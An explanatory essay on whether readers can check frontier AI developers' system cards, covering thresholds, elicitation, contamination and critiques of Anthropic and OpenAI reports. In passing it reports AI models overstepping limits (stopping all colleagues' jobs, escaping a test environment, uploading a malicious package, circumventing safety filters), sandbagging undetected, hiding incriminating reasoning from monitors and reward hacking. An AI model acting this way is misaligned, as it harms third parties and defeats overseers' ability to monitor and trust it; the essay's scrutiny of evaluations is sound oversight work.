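# Can readers check what AI developers claim in their reports on frontier models?

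## What a model report contains and what checking it involves

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies that build these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, usually publish a long model report with each new one, which may be called a system card, model card or technical report. In it, the company describes its own tests of what the model can do and how it behaves, states some of the limits of the model and the tests, and draws conclusions about safety. Outsiders have reason to check these claims because the developer is writing about its own product and runs most of the tests itself. Whether they can depends a good deal on what the report contains.

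Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that turns model reports into trading cards, indexes 28 reports from nine developers, dated from April 2025 to September 2026. The one for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is 28,000 words long by the site's count. A model report normally appears on the day of the release, so it explains what the developer has already decided about whether to release the model, to whom, and with which safeguards. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model released in two forms. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the general public with filters on dangerous biology and cybersecurity requests, and released Mythos 5.1, which has looser filters, only to vetted people and organisations.

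Model reports go back to *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell and colleagues, 2018), which proposed that developers publish a standard record with each model so that users and regulators could compare models on fairness as well as the usual performance measures. Its examples were a smile detector and a classifier of toxic comments. According to *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021), the record was meant to be a page or two long.

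Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 explains that the company publishes a system card with every release, about that one model, and risk reports on a separate schedule, about all its models at the time. In a risk report, the developer argues how large the overall danger is and how far its safeguards reduce it. In the system card, it then has to show only what the new model changes. One Anthropic risk report from February 2026 goes through eight pathways by which a model could do serious damage, such as planting backdoors in code or poisoning the training data of later models.

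### The card for Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 came out with the model on 22 September 2026. Its executive summary begins with the tests Anthropic runs under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for catastrophic risks. The policy sets capability thresholds, levels of ability at which Anthropic has said it will apply stronger safeguards. Two of them, CB-1 and CB-2, concern chemical and biological weapons. According to the Opus 5 card, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a known kind of weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can substitute for the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new kind.

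Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 abilities, and released it with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. In the same summary, it concludes that the model is far from replacing the company's researchers, and that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment is low. Misalignment here means a model pursuing goals its makers did not intend. The summary refers to the August 2026 risk report for the misalignment judgement, so a reader who wants the full argument for it needs both documents.

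The card then covers cyberattack skills, responses to harmful requests, and the model's behavior as an agent, when it writes and runs code or operates a computer by itself. Anthropic's cards follow much the same plan. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which is three weeks older and more than 200 pages long, covers the same subjects in the same order, then adds an alignment assessment of nearly fifty pages, a chapter on the model's welfare, and forty pages of results from tests of general ability.

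Anthropic states in that older card that it ran most of the evaluations in-house. The launch page for Opus 5.5, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026), names two outside evaluators, Frontier Design and METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. Outside evaluators did a modest share of the testing. METR (2026) tried the model on five tasks during ten business days of access, and says it did not try to verify whether the model stayed below any particular threshold. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* that Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, only one of the tests it ran itself, put the model through roughly 2,000 simulated scenarios.

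*"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) lists the nine headings in Mitchell and colleagues' template. The last, "caveats and recommendations", gave limitations a fixed place. The February risk report also has a section headed "Limitations", but Anthropic's system cards scatter them. The Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card covers the model's shortcomings compared with human researchers in the chapter on catastrophic risk, possible blind spots of the behavioural audit in the chapter on alignment, and the reliability of the whole alignment assessment about twenty pages later.

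A limitation statement can describe a weakness of the model or a weakness of the test, and readers can easily miss the difference. A weakness of the model can support a reassuring conclusion, as when Anthropic cites Opus 5.5's weaknesses in biology as grounds for placing it below CB-2. A weakness of the test makes any conclusion from that test less certain.

### From a score to a decision

An invented example shows how a developer gets from evidence to a release. Suppose the developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that could replace a specialist in working out why a laboratory experiment failed. It writes 50 questions, each about one failed experiment. Specialists answer 30 correctly on average, or 60 per cent, while the new model scores 22, or 44 per cent. The developer interprets this score as showing that the model is worse than a specialist at this kind of work. Because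 the threshold for stronger safeguards is the specialist's level, the developer concludes that the model falls below it and releases the model with ordinary safeguards.

Each step in this reasoning can be wrong even if the others are right. With only fifty questions, chance alone leaves a margin of about 14 percentage points on either side of the score. The model's true rate on questions of this kind could lie between 30 and 58 per cent, which is still just under the threshold. With 26 correct answers, the range would be 38 to 66 per cent, and the developer could no longer be confident that the model fell short. The interpretation may also be wrong, because diagnosing an experiment on paper differs from doing it in the lab. And a model that is worse than a specialist could still greatly help someone who has no specialist to ask, in which case the threshold is too high.

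In practice, thresholds such as CB-2 are written in words, with no pass mark. Anthropic draws on automated tests, trials that measure how much a model helps people with a task, attempts by outside experts to draw out dangerous behaviour, and other third-party assessments. Someone has to weigh all this evidence together. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's November card, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the company that its newest model stays below CB-2 but asks what higher number would have put it above the threshold.

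Anthropic concedes that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes the CB-1 threshold, so it treats the model as if it did and applies the protections. An outsider then has less reason to check the test scores and more reason to check whether the protections work.

### What can lie behind a score

The invented model gave its 22 correct answers in a particular set-up. The software around a model in a test is called the harness, and it sets which tools and memory the model has, how many retries it gets and what instructions it starts from. With a search engine for scientific papers and three attempts at each question, the same model might answer 31 correctly, which would put it over the threshold.

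Choosing a good harness is part of elicitation, a developer's effort to get the best performance a model can give. Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique of the Claude Opus 4.6 card, quotes Anthropic's acknowledgment that the model was "clearly under-elicited at this task". The task tested whether the model could carry out harmful actions rarely enough to escape notice. Anthropic added that the under-elicitation undermined its confidence in the results.

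Contamination means that test questions or answers reached the model in training, or that the model can find them during the test. In November 2025 Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 on this point. The company had first reported that it trained the model on only the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a collection of abstract puzzles, but the training had included the public test set. It also replaced a chart of scores on the public test set with scores from a semi-private set that it had kept out of training.

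A model can also score well by reward hacking, which means taking a shortcut instead of doing the task the test was meant to measure. Suppose the scoring program in the invented case gives a point whenever the right cause appears anywhere in an answer. A model that lists fifteen possible causes every time will get most of the points without diagnosing anything.

Finally, a model may show evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognises, or appears to recognise, that it is in a test. It may then behave differently from how it would in ordinary use. Anthropic looks for this awareness by examining the model's internal activity during the behavioural audit. An AI judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that signs of test awareness were connected to a concrete choice the model made. For Opus 5.5, 36 per cent of transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 43 per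 cent for the newer Mythos 5.2. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports these figures from Anthropic and objects that the company barely estimates how the awareness changes what the model does.

Contamination and reward hacking raise scores, while a weak harness and poor elicitation lower them. Evaluation awareness can do either, because a model might respond to what looks like a test by taking more care or by holding back on questions about weapons. The error a reader should worry about depends on the developer's claim. A score that is too high helps a developer advertise its model's skill, while one that is too low helps a developer argue that its model is too weak to be dangerous, as Anthropic does with Opus 5.5 and CB-2.

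### Four kinds of checking

An outsider checking a developer's conclusion may want to see what the developer did, repeat it, rule out another explanation of the result, or judge whether the conclusion follows. People often treat these as the same task, but each requires different materials, and succeeding at one does not mean succeeding at the others.

To see what the developer did, readers need only a full enough description of the test, covering the questions, the version of the model, the harness and the number of attempts. Throughout the Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic marks which of the two configurations it tested. In an appendix it prints the blocklist it used for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. Sometimes a setting is missing. The launch page for Opus 5.5 gives a score of 58.7 per cent on a test of scientific computing, against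 29.0 per cent for Opus 5. *Both Columns, One Vendor* (Maier, 2026) points out that Anthropic states there that it tested Opus 5.5 at maximum reasoning effort, but not which effort level produced the scores for Opus 5. A reader therefore cannot tell how much of the gap comes from the model and how much from the setting.

To repeat a test, an outsider needs the same questions and the same model. Anyone who pays for access to Opus 5.5 can rerun a public benchmark on it. Outsiders cannot repeat the evaluation of covert influence campaigns in the Opus 5.5 card, however well it is described, because Anthropic ran it on a "helpful-only" variant that has reduced safety training and is not offered to the public.

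Reproducing a score does not establish what it means, since a contaminated test will give the same inflated score when rerun. Ruling out another explanation takes a new experiment or evidence that the first one did not use. In the invented case, an outsider might write 50 new questions, supply better tools, and read the model's answers one by one to see whether it had diagnosed anything. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, lists several other explanations for reassuring results about that model's alignment. The model may do some of its reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that read its written reasoning would miss it. It may recognise tests more often than Anthropic estimates. The AI models that graded its behaviour came largely from its own family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. An outsider can think of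 such explanations using only the card, but ruling them out generally takes access to the model, and in some cases to its internals.

Readers don't need access to the model to judge whether the conclusion follows from the evidence, as long as the developer has explained its reasoning. A reader can accept the 22 correct answers, and that they reflect real ability, but still deny that they justify ordinary safeguards. The LessWrong analysis ends with a similar objection, that some verdicts on Opus 4.8 are more confident than the methods warrant, though it adds that none of its findings show the model is unsafe. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the helpful-only variant of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range the company associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation on the influence-campaign test. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the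 test appeared saturated (too easy to distinguish between strong models) and used simulated people as targets. From the card alone, a reader can consider whether that verdict was right or whether Anthropic should have treated the threshold as passed, as it does with CB-1.

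## The view that developers' own reports are a sound basis for judgement

The large developers do not claim that their own tests are enough. For Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used outside testers as well as its own, and one outside tester caught Mythos 5.1 exploiting a flaw in its test environment to read files outside it. Outsiders have also reviewed some of the company's risk reports. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI started an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta later joined. Its *Publications* page lists a technical report on third-party assessments from August 2025.

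Developers think their own testing should be the main evidence, with outside tests added to it. The case for this is that developers have the fullest access to a model and can test it before release, that some details are too dangerous to publish, and that a published report gives others claims to dispute.

### Access that outsiders lack

An outsider who tests the public version of a model may be measuring its safeguards rather than its abilities. When a filter flags a request to Fable 5.1 as a possible cyberattack, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. Anthropic found that the filters fired on all its tests of cyberattack skill, so Fable 5.1 performed almost the same as Opus 4.8. To learn what the new model could do, the company had to test Mythos 5.1 with the safeguards off. In biology tests, the model tended to refuse some tasks, which made it look less able than it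 was, so Anthropic took several scores from an earlier helpful-only version.

Some tests depend on records that only the company has. In one called CoBench, Anthropic gives the model the company's code, logs and internal messages as they stood on a past date, and asks it to find the cause of a problem that Anthropic's engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85 per cent, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower.

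The company also monitors the model while its own staff use it, and found Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than one in 10,000 of the monitored responses. If the rate were exactly one in 10,000, an outsider who read 2,000 responses would have about an 18 per cent chance of seeing at least one case.

Outside evaluators also rely on the access developers give them. METR, whose findings Anthropic prints in the card, based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from the company, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It agreed that the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks. This agreement would be stronger evidence if METR had collected the scores itself. METR did run a few tests of its own, and found the model below expert level on the two that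 needed the most judgement.

### Testing before release

A developer has the model before anyone else and decides who gets it. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 guide to how its members test for dangerous abilities, points out that some risks begin before release. Someone could steal the model during training, or the model could take unexpected actions inside the company. The Forum estimates that developers can compare a new model with older ones on automated tests within days, and that closer testing of a model near a threshold takes up to a couple of weeks, or longer if something worrying turns up.

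In early 2026, test results changed Anthropic's plans for Claude Mythos Preview. The company held the model back from wide use among its own staff for a 24-hour review. Further tests showed that the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers by itself, and Anthropic released it only to a small group of partners for defensive use. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction.

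However, the 24-hour review missed a lot. Anthropic writes in the card that it did not know how risky the early versions were when it first let staff use them. A few dozen significant incidents followed. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation job, and the model stopped everyone's similar jobs despite a warning to be careful. The company's automated audit had revealed little about how serious such behaviour could be, because it imitated long sessions on networked computers poorly. Anthropic was still better placed than anyone else to find out, since the incidents happened on its own systems.

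### Details too dangerous to publish

A full account of a biology test could help someone build a weapon, so the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) sorts information into three tiers. Anyone may see the research question, the general method, the participants' background, the main findings, the limitations and a sample question stripped of dangerous details. Full threat scenarios and detailed methods should go only to trusted researchers, other developers and government agencies. Developers should share their private datasets, and any specific weakness that makes a model give out dangerous information, only with the few parties who need to act on them. They may share a weakness more widely once they have fixed it, or after a set time such as a year.

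Under these rules, a reader of the invented test on failed experiments would learn both scores but see only one of the 50 questions and little of the developer's elicitation. The reader would therefore struggle to tell whether the questions were good, or whether a better set-up would have raised the score. The Forum's experts disagreed about elicitation, but many wanted developers to publish their methods. The Forum suggests that developers could at least state how many hours they spent on it.

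Some experts also argue that developers should be more open when they claim that a model lacks an ability. Publishing the details does less harm if the model lacks the dangerous ability, and outsiders need them to assess the claim. Anthropic makes such a claim when it concludes that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2. To support it, Anthropic publishes the scale on which experts rated the model's help, from 0 to 4, and some of their ratings. The biologists' median was 2, meaning that the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. Readers can see that the experts disagreed, but they cannot see the conversations behind the ratings.

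The security argument covers only some of what developers withhold. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report omits many of the indicators the company uses to judge whether AI is speeding up its own research. Anthropic removed them as sensitive, and they may well be, but publishing them would not enable anyone to make a pathogen.

### Checks inside the company

A guide from the Frontier Model Forum, which mostly describes members' practices rather than setting rules, gives several ways to limit the conflict of interest in self-testing. Most developers separate the people who assess a model from those who build it. Some have reviewers check the methodology for mistakes and ask whether another approach would have led to a different conclusion. Developers may also separate the assessors from the final decision-maker, so that the assessors can report bad results without direct pressure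 from the project. The decision-maker then takes formal responsibility for the remaining risk.

Anthropic explains in the Mythos Preview card that its specialists write up the evidence, colleagues comment on it, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision. Google DeepMind (2025) says its assessments include an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable.

Some developers preregister a test by writing down the questions, scoring rules and planned analysis before they run it. In the invented case, this would stop the developer from throwing out ten questions after seeing that the model did well on them. The Forum warns that preregistration is sometimes undesirable, because the field is young and testers often notice a test's flaws only while running it. A developer could still publish the original plan and explain each change.

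These arrangements protect assessors against pressure from the team that wants to release the model. They offer less protection against interests that the whole company shares, and outsiders generally have to rely on the company's own account of how well the arrangements worked.

### Something to contradict

On 2 April 2025 Google told a reporter that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and that a model card was "forthcoming". A week later, Fortune (2025) reported that the company had still not published one. Until it did, nobody could dispute what Google had tested or what it had found.

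A developer that publishes may get some credit for it. OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded the chain of thought (CoT) of several released models during reinforcement learning (RL). The CoT is the reasoning a model writes before its answer, and grading it can teach the model to leave out incriminating thoughts. OpenAI found no clear sign that the models had become harder to monitor, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. A reviewer at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the evidence in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* and concluded that it removed about 80 per cent of the concern.

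The threat of contradiction is weaker where outsiders cannot repeat the test, as with CoBench or anything run on a helpful-only version.

### Findings against the developer's interest

The best evidence that developers write these reports in good faith is that they include bad news. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as "low", up from an earlier "very low". It first made the change in its August risk report, after disclosures about how its models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic believed its arguments probably still supported "very low", but the incidents had made it less certain. If it had only wanted to reassure readers, it could have used those arguments to keep the old rating.

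Anthropic also lists corrections at the front of its cards. The day after it published the Mythos Preview card, it removed a quotation from Claude Opus 4.6 that it had wrongly attributed to the new model. It also corrected its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group that had assessed the model's welfare. Two days later, Anthropic made a correction that matters more for safety, in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for the same model. It clarified that its testers had tried to defeat one key component of its monitoring system, not the full system.

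OpenAI has made comparable admissions. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states, as one of seven main points at the start, that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating there. When OpenAI pushed it to underperform deliberately on tests (sandbagging), it could do so undetected. OpenAI gave the finding the same prominence in the shorter *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day. The company later corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had misconfigured the evaluation.

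The nearest example from Google DeepMind is milder. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an archive's record of the document, the company disclosed that the model had reached its alert threshold for cyberattack skills but not the critical level. Such an admission is less damaging to a developer, because news that a model is good at hacking also suggests to customers that it is good with software. OpenAI gains nothing similar by announcing that Astra is harder to monitor. Google DeepMind is franker about uncertainty in its Gemini 3 Pro report, where it calls its estimates of the harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse highly uncertain because historical and empirical data are lacking.

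### Whether candour exposes omissions

If one developer finds ten problems and publishes all of them, and another finds twenty and publishes ten, their reports will look equally candid. Even an honest developer cannot report problems it has not found.

Anthropic made the same kind of training error that OpenAI reported, and its account in the Opus 4.6 card was incomplete. The company disclosed that it had accidentally exposed a small amount of the model's written reasoning to the grading process. A separate, larger error of the same kind had also affected the model, but Anthropic noticed it only after it had affected Mythos Preview too. Readers of the card therefore got an honest account of the small error but had no way to learn of the larger one. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood Research thanks Anthropic for its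 openness but argues that a company with better processes would have caught the problem. It adds that the errors may not be typical of Anthropic's safety work, since the company relied little on written reasoning for its conclusions about risk.

Anthropic says its earlier system cards described only milder forms of the behaviour that led it to raise its risk rating. In the case that worried it most, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. The model repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet.

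The corrections give a rough idea of what a careful reader could catch. In the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic at first gave the misalignment risk as "low" in the summary and "very low" in the body, a mismatch that anyone who read both passages could have spotted. Readers could not have discovered two other mistakes from the cards. In the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card, Anthropic described a change to the grading of a test called BenchCAD, although the published scores came from runs without that change. In the Opus 4.8 card, it gave the limit for one test as a million tokens (the small chunks of text that models process), although there had been no limit.

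A weak test is just as hard to spot. In a footnote, OpenAI attributed GPT-5.5's low score on hateful content to requests to translate offensive text, which its policies allow. That may be right, but readers cannot see the requests or tell whether OpenAI looks as hard for mistakes behind its good scores. OpenAI does sometimes check good scores. When Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known software flaws, OpenAI worried about contamination and built a new version from 20 more recent flaws. Astra still did much better than Sol.

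Candid reporting can at least give readers grounds to doubt a developer's conclusion. OpenAI says that Astra is better aligned than Sol, partly because it drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But Astra's written reasoning also reveals less. If the monitoring relied on that reasoning, some of the drop in flags could reflect less revealing reasoning rather than better behaviour. Readers can raise this possibility because OpenAI published both findings, though they cannot settle it from the card. OpenAI may not be able to rule out every such explanation either. Transformer, a publication about AI, quotes OpenAI's admission that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

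## The view that the reports ask readers to take the main claims on trust

A developer can describe its tests honestly and still leave readers unable to tell why the results are reassuring. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks what AI companies do about safety, argued this in June 2025 in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. He examined individual tests by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and asked what each result showed. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had made a similar complaint about GPT-4 in 2023.

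With a point about incentives added, the argument runs like this:

1. A developer concludes from its tests that a model lacks some dangerous ability.
2. A result supports that conclusion only if there is reason to think a dangerous model would have scored differently.
3. The reports mostly don't give that reason, or say which result would have changed the developer's mind.
4. A low score is reassuring only if it is close to the best the model can do.
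5. The reports don't show how good the elicitation was, and the signs that outsiders can see are often bad.
6. The developer profits from releasing the model, and no outsider can make it correct a bad test or a bad interpretation. Readers therefore can't assume that it made its undisclosed choices well.
7. So readers who accept the conclusion are taking the developer's word for it.

Even if all of this is right, the model may still be safe, because the argument is only about whether the report gives readers grounds to believe that it is. The two main faults are missing reasoning and weak elicitation, and a developer could fix either one without fixing the other.

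### OpenAI's biology tests of o3

In April 2025, OpenAI released o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Under the company's rules, a model that can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats is rated "High" in biology and needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* says several tests showed the company's models were "on the cusp" of this ability, but OpenAI rated o3 below High.

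OpenAI based the rating on four tests. In one, a version of o3 without safety training answered long questions about each stage of making a biological weapon, and OpenAI noted that the test was "reaching saturation". For the other three, OpenAI compared the models with people.

| Test | Human scores | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 350 multiple-choice questions | Average: 40% | All models did better, including the older GPT-4o |
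| Correcting laboratory protocols, 108 short-answer questions | Median expert: 42%; expert consensus: 54% | Only o3 with web browsing and no safety training beat the median; no model beat the consensus |
| Hands-on and little-known laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | 80th-percentile expert: 63%; expert consensus: 80% | o3 beat the 80th percentile but not the consensus |

Stein-Perlman wrote that o3 matched or substantially beat the expert baseline on all three tests. That overstates the results, because most versions scored below the median expert on the protocol test. But o3 outscored about four in five experts on the last test, whose questions were meant to be too hard for anyone without experience of the work. Readers can fairly ask why a novice with such a model would not get meaningful help.

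OpenAI reports that its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviewed the results and decided that o3 was below the High threshold. OpenAI comes closest to giving a reason when it says that o3 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat, but that the risk was limited because experts already know so much. The threshold is about novices, though, and OpenAI's remark doesn't explain why o3 would fail to help them.

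A defender could reply that answering questions is different from guiding a beginner through laboratory work. The virology result gives this some support, since GPT-4o would already be dangerous if beating the average person on that test were enough to make a model so. But if a high score on the test doesn't show danger, someone still has to say what would, and Stein-Perlman complains that OpenAI never did.

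OpenAI also warned that its results were a lower bound, because better prompting or further training might bring out more ability. The results therefore can't show that a model lacks an ability. This matters little for a model far below a threshold, but a small underestimate could reverse the conclusion about a model close to one.

About four months later, OpenAI's report on its next flagship model, GPT-5, said the company was treating the model as High in biology as a precaution, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. If OpenAI had applied that standard in April, it might well have treated o3 as High too.

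The hacking tests in the o3 card have a similar gap. OpenAI concluded that o3 could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level challenges, of which it solved 59 per cent when allowed twelve attempts at each. Readers cannot tell whether 70 per cent would have been sufficient, or 90. OpenAI also gave a clearer reason, which was that o3 could not complete a realistic attack on a simulated network unless the testers gave it the solution code.

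### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and tasks of two to eight hours

Anthropic gave more of its reasoning for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. The company was worried about a model that could replace an entry-level researcher and so speed up AI development. In the *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, Anthropic argued that it could rule this out if the model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. It also set pass marks for some of its tests, so readers can see which results would have counted against that conclusion.

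The main test used 42 real programming problems that Anthropic estimated would each take a person more than an hour. To pass, a model had to solve more than half of them on average, and Claude averaged 9.65, or 23 per cent. Some of the problems may take a person less than two hours, but this strengthens Anthropic's case, since a model that fails most of the shorter tasks will probably do worse on longer ones.

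The average counts each attempt separately, but Stein-Perlman objects that users can often try several times and keep the best result. Anthropic had once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded in one of ten tries, because such a model "can likely be easily improved". The average doesn't show whether Claude solved the same problems each time, which determines how much ten tries would have raised its score. If it solved only the same ten problems every time, its score would stay at 24 per cent. If it had a 23 per cent chance on every problem at every try, it would solve about 39 of the 42 at least once in ten tries, far above the pass mark. The actual score would presumably fall between these two.

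Extra attempts help only if someone can recognise the one that worked. Programmers with good automated checks often can, but Anthropic wanted to know whether the model could do the tasks reliably, and a single attempt is a reasonable measure of that. In the same card, the company allowed up to thirty attempts at most of its hacking challenges, which isn't necessarily inconsistent, because an attacker may need to succeed only once.

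In another test, Claude had to write a program that removes near-duplicate entries from a file. Anthropic set the pass mark at success in 20 per cent of trials, or six out of 30. Claude succeeded in four, which Anthropic acknowledged was close. A model with a true success rate of exactly 20 per cent would succeed in four or fewer about a quarter of the time, so the result is weak evidence that Claude's true rate was below the pass mark.

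The strongest evidence of weak elicitation comes from RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks that METR made for the two-to-eight-hour range. On the four tasks Anthropic used, a score of 0 matches the starting solution given to the model, and 1 matches a human expert. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.24 in Anthropic's tests. According to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic got 0.21 from the previous model, while METR had got 0.51 from that model on the same tasks, a gap about ten times as large as the one between Anthropic's scores for the two models.

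Anthropic attributed its scores to "internal infrastructural differences" and said they were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman suspects that the real difference was poorer elicitation, but allows that there may have been a good reason. Given the gap between the scores, readers had little reason to treat 0.24 as the best Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do. The model may still have been unable to do the longer tasks, since even 0.51 is well below an expert's score, and Anthropic explained the test's scale but gave no pass mark.

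Anthropic's conclusion was probably still right. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. In April 2025 it put o3 at about an hour and a half, and found o3 more capable than other public models, which by then included Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Stein-Perlman likewise says that Meta's model was not dangerous, but that Meta's tests had not shown this. Meta had ruled out dangerous hacking skills using tests so poorly run that other researchers raised one score from 5 to 100 per cent.

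### Thresholds need reasons too

A threshold doesn't help readers much if they can't tell why the developer chose it. To reach the threshold in one of Anthropic's biology tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to match or beat experts on more than 80 per cent of 33 questions, which Anthropic took to mean 27. It beat them on 17, just over half, so Anthropic counted it as below the threshold. Stein-Perlman calls the threshold for the equivalent test of Claude 4 "absurd".

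Stein-Perlman says the same of the threshold for a trial of how much the model helps people plan. In Anthropic's trial of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, participants spent twelve hours over two days drafting a plan, some with the model and some with only the internet. Outside participants averaged 24 per cent without Claude and 50 per cent with it, and Anthropic's staff averaged 27 and 57 per cent, so the model roughly doubled the scores. Anthropic's analysis suggested that a fivefold improvement in a realistic trial would mean significant extra risk and that anything up to 2.8 times was acceptable, and it applied a similar standard here. But a group that scores 24 per cent without the model can't improve fivefold on a scale that stops at 100. A 2.8-fold improvement was possible, at 67 per cent for the outsiders and 76 for the staff, so the problem doesn't overturn Anthropic's verdict. It does suggest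 that nobody had checked whether the trial's scale allowed a fivefold improvement.

Stein-Perlman thinks it should be easy for companies to explain how they interpret results and what would change their minds. I doubt it is always easy, partly because Anthropic says it is unsure how improvement on a test translates into real-world help, and relies on a probabilistic model for its best estimates. The argument readers are missing may not fully exist yet, in which case a fuller report would show how much of the company's conclusion is judgement.

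Anthropic also withholds some biology thresholds and results as sensitive, though it shares the complete assessment with its outside testers. Sensitivity is a reasonable excuse in biology, but it can't explain a missing pass mark on a software test.

### Profit and the choice of tests

A developer makes money from releasing a model and has to pay for stronger safeguards, so it has a motive to find the model safe enough. This could bias its conclusions without anyone lying. If staff investigate every alarming result for bugs and bad questions but accept reassuring results at once, they will miss the mistakes that made the model look safe, even though each correction may be justified.

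A change in Anthropic's use of LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions, shows how hard it is to judge motives from outside. In the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card, the company said that the test was saturated and that it no longer considered it a valid way to rule out danger. Stein-Perlman points out that for Claude 4, Anthropic reported that its models were below the threshold without mentioning its earlier view. Anthropic may have had a good reason, forgotten its earlier view, or leaned towards a convenient result. Calling it dishonest would require evidence that Anthropic still considered the test invalid for this purpose and used it anyway. Stein-Perlman doesn't claim that, and says that some of the companies' odd choices may be justified.

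Honest staff can still choose tests badly, so showing that they are honest isn't enough. Preregistering the tests and pass marks, or having someone with no stake in the release choose them, would help more.

Commercial incentives don't always favour low scores. OpenAI released the GPT-6.2 models on 17 November 2026, the same day it published their system card. Its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* offers Astra as the model for customers' "hardest projects".

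OpenAI has also reached conclusions that set back its own work. In August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that a coming model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached "Critical" in hacking, the top level of OpenAI's scale. It had come to that view only the night before. OpenAI then paused internal work that didn't meet the stricter safeguards it brought in for Astra, and limited access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities. A company with a motive to play down danger may therefore still conclude that a model could be dangerous, but the motive is a reason to look harder at choices that only the company can see.

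Developers who publish their tests also expose themselves to more criticism, because critics can only criticize the tests they know about. In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, compared eight developers and found no mention of cybersecurity testing for DeepSeek's R1, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

### The same claims in late 2026

Both companies now concede the biological abilities they denied for some models in 2025. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra High, and Anthropic treats Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 abilities, so a weak test matters less at that level. Claims like the one about o3 now concern the next level up. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra is not Critical in biology, a level that concerns experts pursuing new pathogens, and Anthropic says its models fall short of CB-2.

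OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is better organised than the o3 card. It groups the biology tests by the threshold they help to assess and labels the others "additional informational assessments", so readers can see which tests are meant to count. But the same step is still missing. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of a test in which Astra had to run several weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms. OpenAI says it does not yet have an "indicative threshold" for how much help would be concerning. It is good that OpenAI admits this, but without a threshold readers can't tell what result would have worried the company.

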